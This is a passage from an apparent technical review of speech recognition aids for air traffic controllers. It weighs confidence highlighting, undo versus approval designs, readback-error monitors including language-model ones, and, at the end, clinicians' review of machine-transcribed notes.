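If the software's confidence scores were as informative as Whisper's, between one in four and one in five highlights would mark an error, compared with about half of Whisper's suspect words. The share is lower because correct entries outnumber wrong ones by almost 40 to 1, compared with about 12 to 1 for Whisper's words, so there are more false highlights for each true one. As the software makes fewer errors, the share of highlights that mark one will fall further unless its confidence scores improve too.

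Highlighting could still greatly reduce the attention that checking requires. At one second per check, a controller who checks only highlighted entries spends less than five seconds for each wrong entry they reach, instead of 40. However, they would not check the 11 of 24 wrong entries that have no highlight. A looser threshold would highlight more of these, but it would also add false highlights.

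These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has published such rates for the Vienna software. Its confidence scores could be better, because it also takes into account which aircraft are present and which commands make sense. But they could also be less useful for highlighting errors. If a system already withholds low-confidence results, as Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues require for callsigns, the errors that reach the screen are mostly those with high confidence scores. Designers could instead display some of the withheld results and mark them as doubtful. Controllers could then accept or correct some entries that would otherwise be missing, but more wrong values would appear on the screen.

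### Did people correct more with the marks?

Kuhn and colleagues also tested whether confidence marks help people correct a transcript. Thirty-six German speakers edited text while listening to a recording they couldn't replay. Each worked once without marks, once with about 4% of the words underlined, and once with 13 to 21% underlined. They reduced the error rate by 47%, 48% and 45% respectively, so the marks made no measurable difference.

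When fewer words were underlined, the odds that participants changed a wrong word were 2.6 times as high if that word was underlined. This may be because the marks drew attention away from other errors, which would cancel the benefit, or because the software gave low scores to obviously garbled words, which people would have corrected anyway. When more words were underlined, there was no clear link between the marks and the corrections. Several participants found the marks irritating or began to ignore them.

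The task resembles a controller's in that participants had to check text against speech they had just heard, without pausing. But they had not spoken the words themselves, and correcting errors was their only task. Controllers have less time to spare, so they may benefit more from highlights that mark real errors and be hindered more by false ones.

### Do unmarked entries get less attention?

A controller who sees the display mark doubtful entries may conclude that the others are safe. The example shows how much this could matter. Suppose controllers catch half of the 24 wrong entries when there are no marks, leaving 12. With marks, they catch 12 of the 13 marked errors:

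- If they still catch half of the 11 unmarked errors, six or seven errors remain in total.
- If they catch only two of the unmarked errors, ten remain.
- If they stop checking unmarked entries, 12 remain, as many as before.

In the last case, the controllers still save a lot of effort, which they can spend on the traffic. But nearly all the remaining errors are in entries that look trustworthy. Some may be especially plausible, such as a callsign that the software confused with a similar one on its list of aircraft. A colleague who reads the label later might also assume the value is right because it isn't marked.

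An experiment with language models gives some reason for concern. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people difficult medical questions and gave them a language model's answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no sign of the model's uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading behind uncertain words. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

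People who saw the shaded words agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty, but they were no more accurate (65% compared with 66%). Scores for each step did not increase agreement, but people who saw them checked less, opening links for 32% of questions instead of 56% and searching the web for 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these people used the scores to judge the answer and felt less need for outside evidence.

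The experiment measured people's response to whole answers, so it doesn't prove that they trusted the unshaded words more. The participants also didn't work in medicine and couldn't know the answer in advance, whereas a controller knows what they said. Controllers can check against that memory in about a second, without a web search. They are therefore probably less tempted to let a confidence mark replace the check, although a busy controller might still do so.

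To find out, researchers would need to compare how many unmarked errors controllers correct when other entries are marked and when none are. If they count only corrections of marked errors, highlighting could seem to work even if the labels were no more accurate than before.

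## When is undo enough, and when should the system ask first?

Undo works for an error that the controller notices quickly and can reverse in only one way, such as handing an aircraft to the wrong colleague. It can't fix an error that nobody notices. Asking for approval before an entry takes effect might catch one, but only if controllers read the entry before they click. The main test of software that acts first and lets controllers undo, done with apron controllers at Frankfurt in 2022, gives good evidence of how much work this design saves but much weaker evidence of how many errors it leaves uncorrected.

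### From one transmission to four changes on the screen

*Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which was part of a German research project called STARFiSH. DLR connected its speech software to a commercial ground-guidance system, which displays aircraft and their taxi routes on an airport map. The system carried out recognized commands at once, without asking the controller to confirm them.

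In one example, a controller greets Lufthansa 422 (DLH422) and tells the pilot to wait for an oncoming Air France A321, continue along taxiways N8 and L, and stop before L6. The speech recognizer gets three words wrong, writing "to" for "two", "frans" for "france" and "holding" for "hold". The understanding software still extracts the right five commands: a greeting, give way, continue, a taxi route and stop.

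The guidance system ignores the greeting. It highlights DLH422, draws the route along N8 and L, and puts a stop symbol at L6. For the give-way instruction, it first works out that the controller meant AFR2AD, the oncoming A321, and then places a symbol between the two aircraft. The controller can leave all of this alone, change it or reject it.

Some of these changes are harder to check than an altitude in a radar label. The controller never said "AFR2AD", so they can only compare the symbol with the traffic they had in mind. One command can also have several effects. A taxi command may clear the flight to taxi, draw a new route and cancel an earlier stop, though the controller may have been thinking only of the route.

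### Twice the usual traffic

Fourteen controllers took part over five days in the airport's training simulator. Three worked at a time, at positions called East, Center and West. Each spoke to a simulation pilot, a person who answered by radio and moved the simulated aircraft. The researchers scheduled 106 aircraft in half an hour, as many as Frankfurt could realistically expect in a full hour in 2019. The extra traffic made up for towing and other work that the simulation left out, and kept the controllers busy.

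Each day had six half-hour runs. Controllers had speech support in three of them and entered commands by mouse in the other three.

| | During the trial | Reanalysis after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Words wrong | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Commands recognized | 88.7% | 91.8% |
| Commands wrong | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| Commands with no output | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| Callsigns recognized | 95.2% | 97.4% |
| Callsigns wrong | 2.3% | 1.3% |

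The project's headline figure, 91.8%, comes from the reanalysis. During the trial, the software had no push-to-talk signal and split some transmissions in the wrong place, so the researchers later separated the recordings correctly and ran the software again. The second column is the better forecast because a working control room would have the signal, but the first shows what the controllers had to check. By the published counts, each controller gave about 350 commands an hour, and the software failed on one about every minute and a half.

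### Fewer inputs, and fewer corrections than failures

Kleinert, Shetty and colleagues report in *Apron Controller Support by Integration of Automatic Speech Recognition* that controllers made 15% as many manual inputs with speech support as without it. The simulation pilots, who also had speech support in some runs, made 40% as many with it as without it.

This difference arises partly because simulation pilots had to click on aircraft for information they needed on the radio, but they also had a stronger reason to correct errors. If a simulation pilot ignored a missing command, the aircraft did not do what the controller had asked, whereas if a controller ignored it, the aircraft usually followed the instruction anyway because the simulation pilot had heard it. The researchers saw controllers skip some corrections. They had expected this because controllers in earlier simulations had not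 made all the required manual inputs either.

The two papers don't report how many errors stayed in the system, but figures for two command types allow a rough estimate. Even in the reanalysis, the software failed on 7.7% of pushback commands and 10.7% of instructions to stop before a taxiway. If controllers had entered all the failed commands by hand, their inputs for these command types should have fallen to about 8% and 11% of their level in the manual runs, but they fell to 3.5% and 4.9%. Controllers therefore seem to have replaced fewer than half of the failed commands, and the share is even lower if they also skipped some entries in the manual runs. This is only a hint, because one input may not correspond exactly to one command, but it is close to the half that controllers corrected in Vienna.

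Speech support freed up attention at two of the three positions. Controllers did the same kind of color-word task as in Vienna for ten minutes of each run. With speech support, their average number of correct answers rose from 32.8 to 51.1 at Center and from 89.5 to 113.6 at West, but fell from 56.5 to 53.0 at East. Kleinert, Shetty and colleagues called the two gains statistically significant, but according to the later journal article, both fall short of the usual standard.

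The ratings were more consistent. Average workload fell from 10.2 to 8.0 out of 20, excluding one item that some controllers had apparently misread. Situation awareness rose from 4.2 to 4.6 out of 6. Confidence in the automation averaged 4.6 out of 6, and controllers rated its usefulness (5.1) higher than its accuracy (4.3).

Early versions of the software made more mistakes, and controllers complained that having to check everything gave them less freedom in their timing. The complaints stopped as errors became rarer. Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues take this as a sign of safety, but the complaints would also have stopped if controllers had begun to check less.

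One comment after the final runs was that you could always see whether there were errors. This is weak evidence, since nobody can report an error they overlooked. The simulation made errors unusually conspicuous. In two out of three runs with speech support, the software's output also steered the simulated aircraft, so a wrong entry could send one down the wrong taxiway. Another comment was that errors would be less critical in real life because a pilot would not follow them. That is true, but real errors would be easier to miss for the same reason. The researchers considered eye tracking but chose the color-word task because it was simpler, so the trial does not show how often controllers looked at the entries.

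### The list of commands that distracted controllers

The team developed the display in four rounds, with 30 users over 29 days of testing. An early version listed every recognized command in a table so users could find mistakes easily. The table distracted the people handling traffic and did not help them, so the team removed it from the controllers' screens. This fits the naval experiments, in which lists of recent changes helped only people who had time to read them.

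Instead of the table, the system showed each command's effect on the map, using the same symbols as a manual entry where possible so that controllers had less to learn. Controllers also needed to know which changes came from the software, so the system highlighted the addressed aircraft. It gave extra feedback for changes that are barely visible when made by hand, such as the transfer of an aircraft to another position.

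A route on the map is easier to judge than a line of text because it shows the aircraft's predicted path. The map helps less when the system misses a command. The system displayed a notice when it found no command in a transmission, but a controller who gave five commands and saw the effects of four would presumably have had to notice the missing one without help.

### A route changed twice

The team also found that undo was ambiguous and had side effects for some actions, such as changing a taxi route. As an invented example, suppose DLH422 has a route along N8 and L to stand V106, with a stop before L6.

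1. The controller gives another flight a route along N11 and N, and the software assigns this route to DLH422. The stop at L6 disappears because L is no longer on the route.
2. A minute later, the controller sends DLH422 to stand V158 instead. The software understands this correctly and extends the wrong route to the new stand.
3. The controller now notices that the line on the map follows the wrong taxiways.

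The pilot has heard only the instructions for DLH422 and is still taxiing along N8 and L, now toward V158. An undo button could do any of the following:

| What "undo" could mean | Route it would produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the latest change | N11 and N to V106 | Wrong taxiways, wrong stand |
| Go back to the original route | N8 and L to V106 | Right taxiways, wrong stand |
| Remove only the wrong change | N8 and L to V158 | Right, but the screen has never shown this route before |

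The controller wants the third meaning, but the software would have to identify which change was wrong and build a new route from what remained. It would also have to determine whether to restore the stop at L6, which makes no sense if the aircraft has already passed it.

In Frankfurt, users found it easier to skip undo and enter the route they wanted, which replaced the wrong one. Entering a route means the same thing whatever happened before, but it takes more work than a single click, and the controller has to remember what they told the pilot. It also corrects only half of the error, because the other flight still lacks its route and nothing in DLH422's correction shows this.

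In the reanalysis, instructions to taxi along certain taxiways produced about 114 of the roughly 424 wrong commands, more than any other type in the published breakdown. A simple undo therefore worked badly for the type of command that most often needed correction.

Even a well-defined undo can make matters worse if the mistake was the controller's. Suppose the controller meant to say N8 but said N11, and the software entered N11 correctly. The entry looks wrong, so the controller changes it to N8. The map now shows a route via N8, but the pilot is still following the instruction to use N11. The right remedy is to radio the pilot. As Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues point out, the system can't distinguish a controller's mistake from its own, so it can't show the controller which remedy to use.

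### A handover with one way back

A handover passes an aircraft from one controller's position to another's. It has only one previous state, and the Frankfurt system always offered a one-click undo for it. The researchers considered handover the most critical command, because after a mistaken one the system would discard everything the first controller then said to that aircraft.

Even here, the controller needs to notice an error quickly, because correcting it takes more work as more happens afterward. If the controller gives DLH422 two more commands before noticing the mistake, undo brings back the aircraft but not the two commands, which the controller must then enter by hand.

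In an earlier trial with six controllers from Prague and Vienna, the software handled this command differently. Kleinert, Helmke and colleagues, in *Reducing Controller Workload by Automatic Speech Recognition Assisted Radar Label Maintenance* (2019), report that the callsign changed color when the software recognized a handover, and the controller had time to reject it before the aircraft moved to the next position.

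In the same paper, Kleinert, Helmke and colleagues rank recognition failures by how much they disrupt the controller. The mildest is no recognition, which requires the same manual entry as before. A wrong value is worse, and a command in the wrong aircraft's label is the worst. In their trial, 4.8 to 6.6% of commands were wrong even after filtering, and correcting them took too much of the controllers' capacity even in medium traffic.

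They also found that delay can create work. Recognition began only when the controller released the button, so values sometimes appeared late. Controllers assumed the software had missed the command and began to enter it themselves, and the value appeared while they were doing so.

### Effort, exposure and silence

The three ways of arranging the check differ in how they treat correct entries as well as wrong ones.

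| | Explicit approval | Timed acceptance | Act-then-undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks needed for a correct entry | One | None | None |
| When a correct entry takes effect | After the click | After the wait, or sooner with a click | At once |
| A wrong entry the controller notices after six seconds | Never takes effect | Never takes effect if the wait is longer | Has been in effect for six seconds |
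| What silence does | Keeps the entry out | Lets the entry in | Leaves the entry in |

At Frankfurt's pace and error rates, 350 commands an hour would produce about 310 correct entries, 15 wrong entries and 26 missing ones. Requiring controllers to approve each entry would add 310 clicks an hour on correct entries, or about one every 12 seconds. Asking once per transmission, which contained 2.4 commands on average, would cut the clicks by more than half, but controllers could more easily approve one wrong command along with several right ones.

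When software needs explicit approval, any entry the controller doesn't confirm stays out of the system. This is safer when the entry is wrong, but it can do more harm than good overall. Suppose a busy controller leaves a tenth of the entries unconfirmed. Each hour, this keeps out one or two wrong entries and 31 correct ones. Even if a wrong entry does ten times as much harm as a missing one, the missing entries do more harm than the wrong ones would have. Controllers are also most likely to fall behind on confirming entries in heavy traffic, when colleagues and monitoring tools most need current data.

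The time for which an error stays in effect depends mainly on whether anyone notices it. For act-then-undo, the average is

**time exposed = (1 − u) × T + u × R**

where u is the share of wrong entries that the controller does not notice, T is the time it takes to notice and fix the others, and R is the time until a later command replaces the wrong value. Suppose controllers miss 40% of wrong entries, fix the rest after six seconds, and a missed value stays for three minutes. The average exposure is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 180, or about 76 seconds.

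With a ten-second wait before acceptance, the errors that controllers notice never take effect, and the rest take effect ten seconds later. This lowers the average time an error stays in effect only to 68 seconds. With explicit approval, the average is about 70 seconds if controllers click after six seconds and still miss 40% of the errors. If they missed only 20%, it would fall to 35 seconds with explicit approval and 41 with act-then-undo. The timing of an arrangement therefore matters much less than any effect it has on how carefully controllers look.

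*Understanding Tower Controller Communication for Support in Air Traffic Control Displays*, by Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues, reports trials of several systems in simulated control towers. In Braunschweig, ten controllers each ran three simulated airports with a system that accepted entries after ten seconds. They liked this rule and the highlighting colors most. But checking the output slowed some of them, because with manual entry they had written while they spoke. Controllers also tended to rely on the software too much when it worked well.

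In a trial in Norway, six Hungarian controllers used a system that applied each command unless they rejected it. They said that entering commands by hand had given them a chance to check themselves, which they lost when the software took over. Manual entry makes a controller go through the instruction a second time, which can expose a mistake in the instruction itself. Clicking "accept" takes much less thought, so requiring approval might restore only a little of this benefit.

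### Does asking first make people look?

Aviation psychologists call explicit approval "management by consent", and pilots have long used it with cockpit automation. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, either a clearance with incompatible goals or automation that was going to carry out a clearance inappropriately. The pilots could refuse consent, but they often failed to detect the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure.

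The pilots were particularly bad at detecting conflicts in how the automation would carry out a clearance, and missed these most often when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

A taxi command that also cancels a stop is harder to check than an altitude, and it resembles the conflicts that pilots missed most. If the approval window shows only "taxi via N8 and L", the controller may agree with every word without knowing that the command also cancels the stop. The approval step for such commands should show what will change on the map, including anything the command removes.

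Controllers who must click to approve each entry can also start doing so out of habit. At Frankfurt's error rates, only about one entry in 22 would be wrong, so a controller who approved everything without reading it would usually be right and would seldom learn of the errors. None of these speech recognition trials measured whether confirmation became a habit.

The laboratory experiments on automation bias suggest that people can take the steps of a check without really checking, so requiring an action may not ensure that they do. The word "Verify" did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulation, and some of Manzey and colleagues' students opened every necessary reading but still got the diagnosis wrong. Neither experiment tested a confirmation button.

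To prevent instant approval, designers could, for example, keep the button inactive for a second after the value appears. But with 310 correct entries an hour, controllers would spend more than five minutes of that hour waiting, and they might look elsewhere during each delay.

One advantage of explicit approval for researchers is that it records when the controller clicked. A controller who clicks a tenth of a second after the value appears can't have read it. If controllers click faster over several weeks while catching fewer seeded errors, they are probably approving out of habit. A fair test would give the same controllers the same seeded errors under all three arrangements and count how many they noticed as well as how many they corrected.

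### Asking about only some commands

If requests for approval are rare and often reveal an error, controllers have more reason to read them. Frankfurt's error rates differed widely between commands, so the choice of which commands need approval greatly affects how often a request reveals an error. The table uses the reanalysis to estimate how many entries a controller would be asked to approve for each wrong one.

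| Command | Approvals per wrong entry | Wrong commands in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Give way to another aircraft | 8 | 74 |
| Taxi along certain taxiways | 23 | 114 |
| Turn | 24 | 14 |
| Push back | 80 | 8 |
| Taxi to a destination | 80 | 15 |
| Stop before a taxiway | 110 | 15 |

The software did worst with give-way instructions, which controllers phrase in many different ways. If the system asked for approval of only these, controllers would have to check about 4% of commands, including 17% of the wrong ones.

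Asking is worth the trouble when

**p × g × L > k**

where p is the chance that the entry is wrong, g is the additional share of errors that the controller notices because the system asks, L is the loss from an error that stays, and k is the cost of asking, including the delay to correct entries. Suppose that asking raises the share of errors noticed from 50% to 75% and takes one second each time. For give-way instructions, the controller spends 32 seconds on approvals for each additional error caught. For stops, the price is 440 seconds, so a wrong stop would have to be about 14 times as harmful to justify the same request. No trial has measured g, and if approval becomes routine, it could be close to zero.

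The STARFiSH team planned to ask controllers to approve safety-critical commands before they took effect. It dropped the plan after a failure analysis found no error that posed an unacceptable risk on the apron. Controllers there are not responsible for runways, and the simulated system raised no automatic alerts.

Undo may not be enough where an entry acts on the airport directly. Kleinert, Shetty and colleagues note that modern ground-guidance systems can control stop bars, the rows of red lights that tell a pilot not to cross. If a misheard command turned off a stop bar, a pilot could cross within seconds, and turning the lights back on would not bring the aircraft back. These commands are the best candidates for explicit approval, because the system should not depend on a controller noticing the error after the aircraft has started to move.

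## Can software catch the errors that controllers miss?

Software can catch a wrong entry only if it has something to compare the entry with. It can use the pilot's readback, the altitude the pilot has selected, or rules about what makes sense at the airport. The pilot's readback or selection can reveal a wrong value that looks ordinary, but these checks fail when the software and the pilot make the same mistake. Because errors are rare, even a fairly accurate check can raise more false alarms than real ones.

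### Rules that discard the impossible

The Frankfurt speech software had a few rules about which commands can occur together. An aircraft can't taxi to two parking positions, so if the software extracted two taxi destinations from one transmission, it discarded both. It did the same with a left turn and a right turn that had no other command between them. If it found a pushback and a taxi destination together, it discarded only the destination, which was usually the incorrect one.

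Discarding both destinations may throw away a correct one. According to *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, choosing between them takes detailed knowledge of the airport, which the ground-guidance system has but the speech software doesn't. The guidance system therefore applied its own rules. For example, it ignored an instruction for an arriving flight to taxi to a runway and displayed a message so the controller could investigate.

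Such rules turn wrong entries into missing ones, which usually do less harm. But a rule catches only the kinds of error its designers anticipated. If the software enters taxiway N11 instead of N8 and both lead to the stand, the entry breaks no rule. Entering flight level 110 instead of 120 doesn't break one either.

Traffic data can prevent some errors from arising at all. Like the other systems, the Frankfurt software matched callsigns against a list of aircraft, which it drew from radar and flight plans. The researchers also ran it without this list:

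| | Without traffic data | With traffic data |
|---|---|---|
| Commands recognized | 76.3% | 91.8% |
| Commands wrong | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Commands with no output | 13.7% | 5.4% |
| Callsigns wrong | 9.6% | 1.3% |

The recognition rate rose by 15.5 percentage points for commands and 16.3 for callsigns, so the list seems to have helped mainly by identifying the right aircraft. It can't show whether an altitude or a route is right.

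### Comparing the label with the pilot's selection

A pilot who receives a new altitude normally sets it on the autopilot panel. Many airliners transmit the selected altitude to the ground, and some also transmit the selected heading, so software can compare these values with the label.

Suppose the controller tells a climbing aircraft to climb to flight level 120:

| Label shows | Pilot selects | Result |
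|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | No alarm, and both values are right |
| 110 | 120 | Alarm, because the software made a wrong entry |
| 90 (the old value) | 120 | Alarm, because the software missed the command |
| 120 | 110 | Alarm, because the pilot made a mistake |
| 110 | 110 | No alarm, although both values are wrong |

Unlike an approval step, this comparison can reveal a missing entry. It can also reveal an entry in the wrong label. If the software enters DLH27V's descent in DLH27B's label, neither label will match what its aircraft reports.

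An alarm shows only that two values differ, not which one is wrong. A controller who believes the label might tell the pilot to change a correct selection, so having a recording of the instruction ready to replay would help.

Some differences are also legitimate, because the pilot needs a few seconds to make the selection and some instructions apply only later. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, by Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues, describes an Icelandic instruction to change speed "on conversion", which the pilot may not carry out for another twenty minutes. The software has to recognize such conditions to avoid false alarms. The comparison can't cover taxi routes or handovers, which pilots don't set on the autopilot.

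The dangerous case is the last row of the table. As an invented example, suppose the software enters a wrong altitude for 2% of instructions, the pilot selects a wrong one for 1%, and when both are wrong, the two altitudes match one time in five. If the mistakes are independent, the check misses 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 4 errors per 100,000 instructions. But radio noise can cause the pilot and the software to make the same mistake. If that happens in one instruction in 10,000, it adds 10 errors per 100,000 and more than triples the total.

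The check also raises no alarm if the controller means 120 but says 110, because the label and the selection both match what the controller said.

*Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2021) suggests comparing recognized commands with surveillance data, but gives no results for such a check. The table therefore shows which errors the check could catch, not how well it would work in a control room.

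### How often controllers catch a wrong readback

Controllers are already supposed to check every pilot readback against what they said. The 2021 paper by Helmke and colleagues cites studies from 1993 and 1994 in which controllers caught 90% of readback errors in en route centers, 63% in towers and 50% in approach control. The share they catch seems to fall as radio traffic increases. When a pilot answered a call meant for another aircraft, the people involved noticed only 39% of the time.

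These studies are three decades old, but researchers still use similar figures. *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII* (Jameel and Helmke, 2023) puts the readback error rate at 1 to 4% and the share of those errors that controllers miss at 40 to 60%.

Few of the missed errors cause harm. The 2021 paper cites a calculation that there is one runway incursion for every 163,000 readback errors that controllers leave uncorrected. The calculation leaves out other consequences, such as an aircraft flying at the wrong altitude, but it suggests that a monitor would have to raise a great many correct alarms to prevent one serious event.

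Readback monitors look for pilots' mistakes, but they could also expose wrong entries. Suppose the controller says 120, the software recognizes 110, and the pilot correctly reads back 120. The monitor raises an alarm, which researchers count as false because the pilot made no mistake. But the label wrongly shows 110, and the alarm gives the controller a reason to check it.

If the software instead misrecognizes the pilot, the label is right and the alarm only wastes time. This is probably more common. On the Icelandic recordings, the software got 9.7% of pilots' commands wrong, compared with 4.3% of controllers', partly because pilots shorten what they say and their radio signal is worse.

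### What the HAAWAII monitor detected

HAAWAII, a European research project led by DLR, built a monitor that compares the meaning of a controller's instruction with that of the pilot's readback, because comparing the words would produce constant false alarms. For example, a controller may say "reduce one eight zero knots until DME four miles" and the pilot may correctly read it back with different wording, as "one eighty to DME four".

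The monitor turns both transmissions into structured commands and tracks whether a readback is still due from each aircraft. A neural network then confirms or rejects the alarms for wrong readbacks. Real errors were too rare to train it, so the team created 79,000 artificial ones by changing values in real transcripts.

Helmke and colleagues tested the monitor on recordings from Icelandic airspace, which contained about 2,200 conversations and 87 readback errors. To find out where the software's mistakes came from, they also replaced parts of its output with correct versions prepared by people.

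| What the monitor worked from | Errors detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct commands, prepared by people | 84 of 87 | 19 | 18% |
| Correct transcripts, prepared by people | 82 of 87 | 113 | 58% |
| Sound alone, using rules | 72 of 87 | 163 | 69% |
| Sound alone, using rules and the neural network | 71 of 87 | 145 | 67% |

The complete system detected 82% of the errors, but two out of three alarms were false. Most of the false alarms came from speech understanding. There were 94 more false alarms when the software interpreted perfect transcripts, and another 50 when it also produced the transcripts.

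In a laboratory trial with six Icelandic controllers, the monitor again detected 82% of errors, and only 13% of its alarms were false. That share was low because two-thirds of the laboratory readbacks contained an error, compared with 4% of the real conversations. The monitor flagged 6 of the 25 correct readbacks in the laboratory (24%), but only about 7% of the error-free conversations in the real recordings.

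Published summaries of the project differ. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, repeats the 82% and 67% figures. SESAR JU reports that in tests with five controllers, the software detected over 66% of errors, and fewer than half of its alarms were false.

None of these figures shows how many errors the monitor caught that controllers had missed. Controllers left about 19 of the 87 errors uncorrected. The monitor missed 16 errors in total, so it must have detected at least 3 of those 19 and may have detected all of them. Not all 19 were oversights. Helmke and colleagues point out that a controller might accept a small difference in speed, and that a pilot who notes down a wrong radio frequency will usually sort it out without help.

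### How many alarms are real?

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common errors are:

**share of alarms that are real = e × d ÷ (e × d + (1 − e) × f)**

where e is the share of readbacks that contain an error, d is the share of errors that the monitor detects, and f is the share of correct readbacks that it flags by mistake. Suppose 2% of readbacks are wrong and the monitor detects 82% of these. In 1,000 exchanges there are 20 errors, and the monitor finds about 16.

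| Correct readbacks flagged by mistake | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 16 | 69 | 19% |
| 1% | 16 | 10 | 63% |
| 0.2% | 16 | 2 | 89% |

At 7%, roughly the rate on the Icelandic recordings, four out of five alarms would be false. Controllers in the United States still responded in time to conflict alerts when about half were false, but they might not tolerate four out of five.

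Even a real alarm is useful only if the controller hasn't already noticed the error. If controllers catch half of the errors themselves, and the monitor detects the errors they miss as reliably as the ones they catch, 8 of its 85 alarms would flag errors they had missed. If they catch 90%, as in the old en route study, fewer than 2 would. The monitor would therefore be most useful in busy approach control, where controllers also have the least time for false alarms.

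In 2021, before the Icelandic test, Helmke and colleagues calculated how accurate the software had to be to detect at least half of the readback errors while keeping false alarms to at most one in ten alarms. The chance of misrecognizing either the controller or the pilot had to be about 0.2% (their conclusion gives 0.5%, but their table shows that about one alarm in five would then be false). If the two kinds of error are independent, the rates on the Icelandic recordings give a combined chance of 13.6%, nearly 70 times the target.

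The calculation also shows that a monitor could leave half of the exchanges uninterpreted and still meet both goals, provided it almost never misinterpreted the rest. The Madrid controllers wanted the reverse from callsign highlighting, so a system that both fills in labels and raises alarms may need a much stricter confidence threshold for the alarms.

The number of alarms also depends on what counts as an error. The HAAWAII team decided with the international controllers' federation that leaving out a unit, such as "flight level" or "knots", should count as a readback error. But pilots left out the unit in 26 to 42% of transmissions, which would have produced at least one alarm a minute. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) instead grades errors by their possible consequences. For example, a 1,000-foot altitude error is critical, while "two-fifty" is an acceptable readback of "two five zero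 knots".

The HAAWAII team also proposed giving the controller a few seconds to react. A yellow light would appear at once, turn red only if the controller did not correct the readback, and disappear if they did. This would make alerts less distracting when the controller has already caught the error, but it would not reduce the number of false alarms.

### Language models as readback monitors

Errors in understanding speech caused most of HAAWAII's false alarms, so language models could help considerably. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a small classifier with a general-purpose language model. The classifier first labels a reply as a correct, incorrect, incomplete or non-standard readback, or as not a readback. The language model then receives this label and a few similar examples, identifies the purpose and values of each transmission, and makes the final decision. It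 also explains the decision and suggests a corrected readback.

SCOPE correctly classified 91% of 1,140 exchanges based on Chinese radio traffic. It detected 91% of the incorrect readbacks, while the classifier alone detected 72%. A smaller version was 88% accurate and took 3.2 seconds per exchange, which may be fast enough to warn the controller before the aircraft has fully responded.

These results are hard to compare with HAAWAII's. SCOPE worked from transcripts that people had prepared, so the test left out speech recognition errors. Deng and colleagues made the faulty readbacks, which were 44% of the test, by altering correct ones. They don't report what share of the alarms were false. If only 2% of readbacks were wrong, as in the example above, SCOPE would have to flag no more than about 2% of the correct ones for at least half of its alarms to be real.

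*Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) works directly from audio, but demonstrates readback checking only on individual examples. A convincing test would run such a model on many hours of ordinary radio traffic and count every alarm.

### When the check shares the mistake

A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. A readback monitor compares the controller's command with the pilot's readback, but it often uses the same speech recognizer and the same list of aircraft for both. HAAWAII also used the callsign from one transmission to help recognize the next. This makes recognition more accurate, but if the software matches the controller's command to the wrong aircraft, it may match the readback to the same one and miss the error.

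Helmke and colleagues suggested running several speech recognizers and raising an alarm only when all of them agree. This should reduce false alarms, but it can't increase the number of errors detected, and recognizers trained on the same recordings may make the same mistakes. The pilot's selected altitude is a more independent check because it reaches the ground as data, without passing through the recognizer.

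Suggested corrections can repeat a mistake too. SCOPE creates a corrected readback by moving the callsign to the end of the controller's instruction. If a speech recognizer had transcribed 120 as 110 in that instruction, SCOPE would flag the pilot's correct readback and suggest 110.

Shared mistakes matter even more if controllers rely on the check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that controllers correct half of all wrong entries and the software catches 60% of the rest, leaving 20% uncorrected. If controllers then check less and correct only a fifth, 32% remain, which is still better than 50% without the software. But among the errors that the software can't detect, the share left uncorrected rises from 50% to 80%.

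Some monitoring tools check the aircraft against its label, as if the label were always correct. Suppose again that an aircraft is climbing to flight level 120 while its label shows 110. Such a tool will raise a false alarm when the aircraft climbs through 110. If the controller then tells the pilot to return to 110, the wrong entry will have changed the aircraft's path.

The opposite failure is harder to notice. A colleague who needs a level for another aircraft may see the 110 and conclude that 120 is free. A planning tool that reads the same label will also show 120 as free, which seems to confirm the colleague's conclusion even though both rely on the same wrong number. A conflict alert that uses only radar positions and rates of climb could still expose the problem, but only later, when the aircraft were already close.

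A wrong entry can even make a plausibility rule reject correct commands. This is why a mistaken handover was so disruptive in the Frankfurt system, which accepted commands for an aircraft only from the controller responsible for it.

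## Do clinicians catch the errors in machine-transcribed notes?

Doctors who review machine-transcribed notes catch some errors but leave many others in the notes they sign. In a detailed study of dictated notes, doctors removed about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them, which is close to the share of software failures that controllers corrected in Vienna. Newer software drafts a whole note from a consultation. Researchers have often counted the errors in these drafts but have seldom measured how many of those errors doctors catch.

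In both medicine and air traffic control, a professional speaks, software turns the speech into a record, the professional checks it, and other people act on whatever errors remain. The medical evidence includes notes from real patient care, whereas most of the evidence on controllers comes from simulators.

### From dictation to signature

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health care organizations dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers replayed the recordings to prepare a correct version of each note, then compared it with the software's transcript, the transcriptionist's version and the signed note. They called an error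 clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

| | Software's transcript | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
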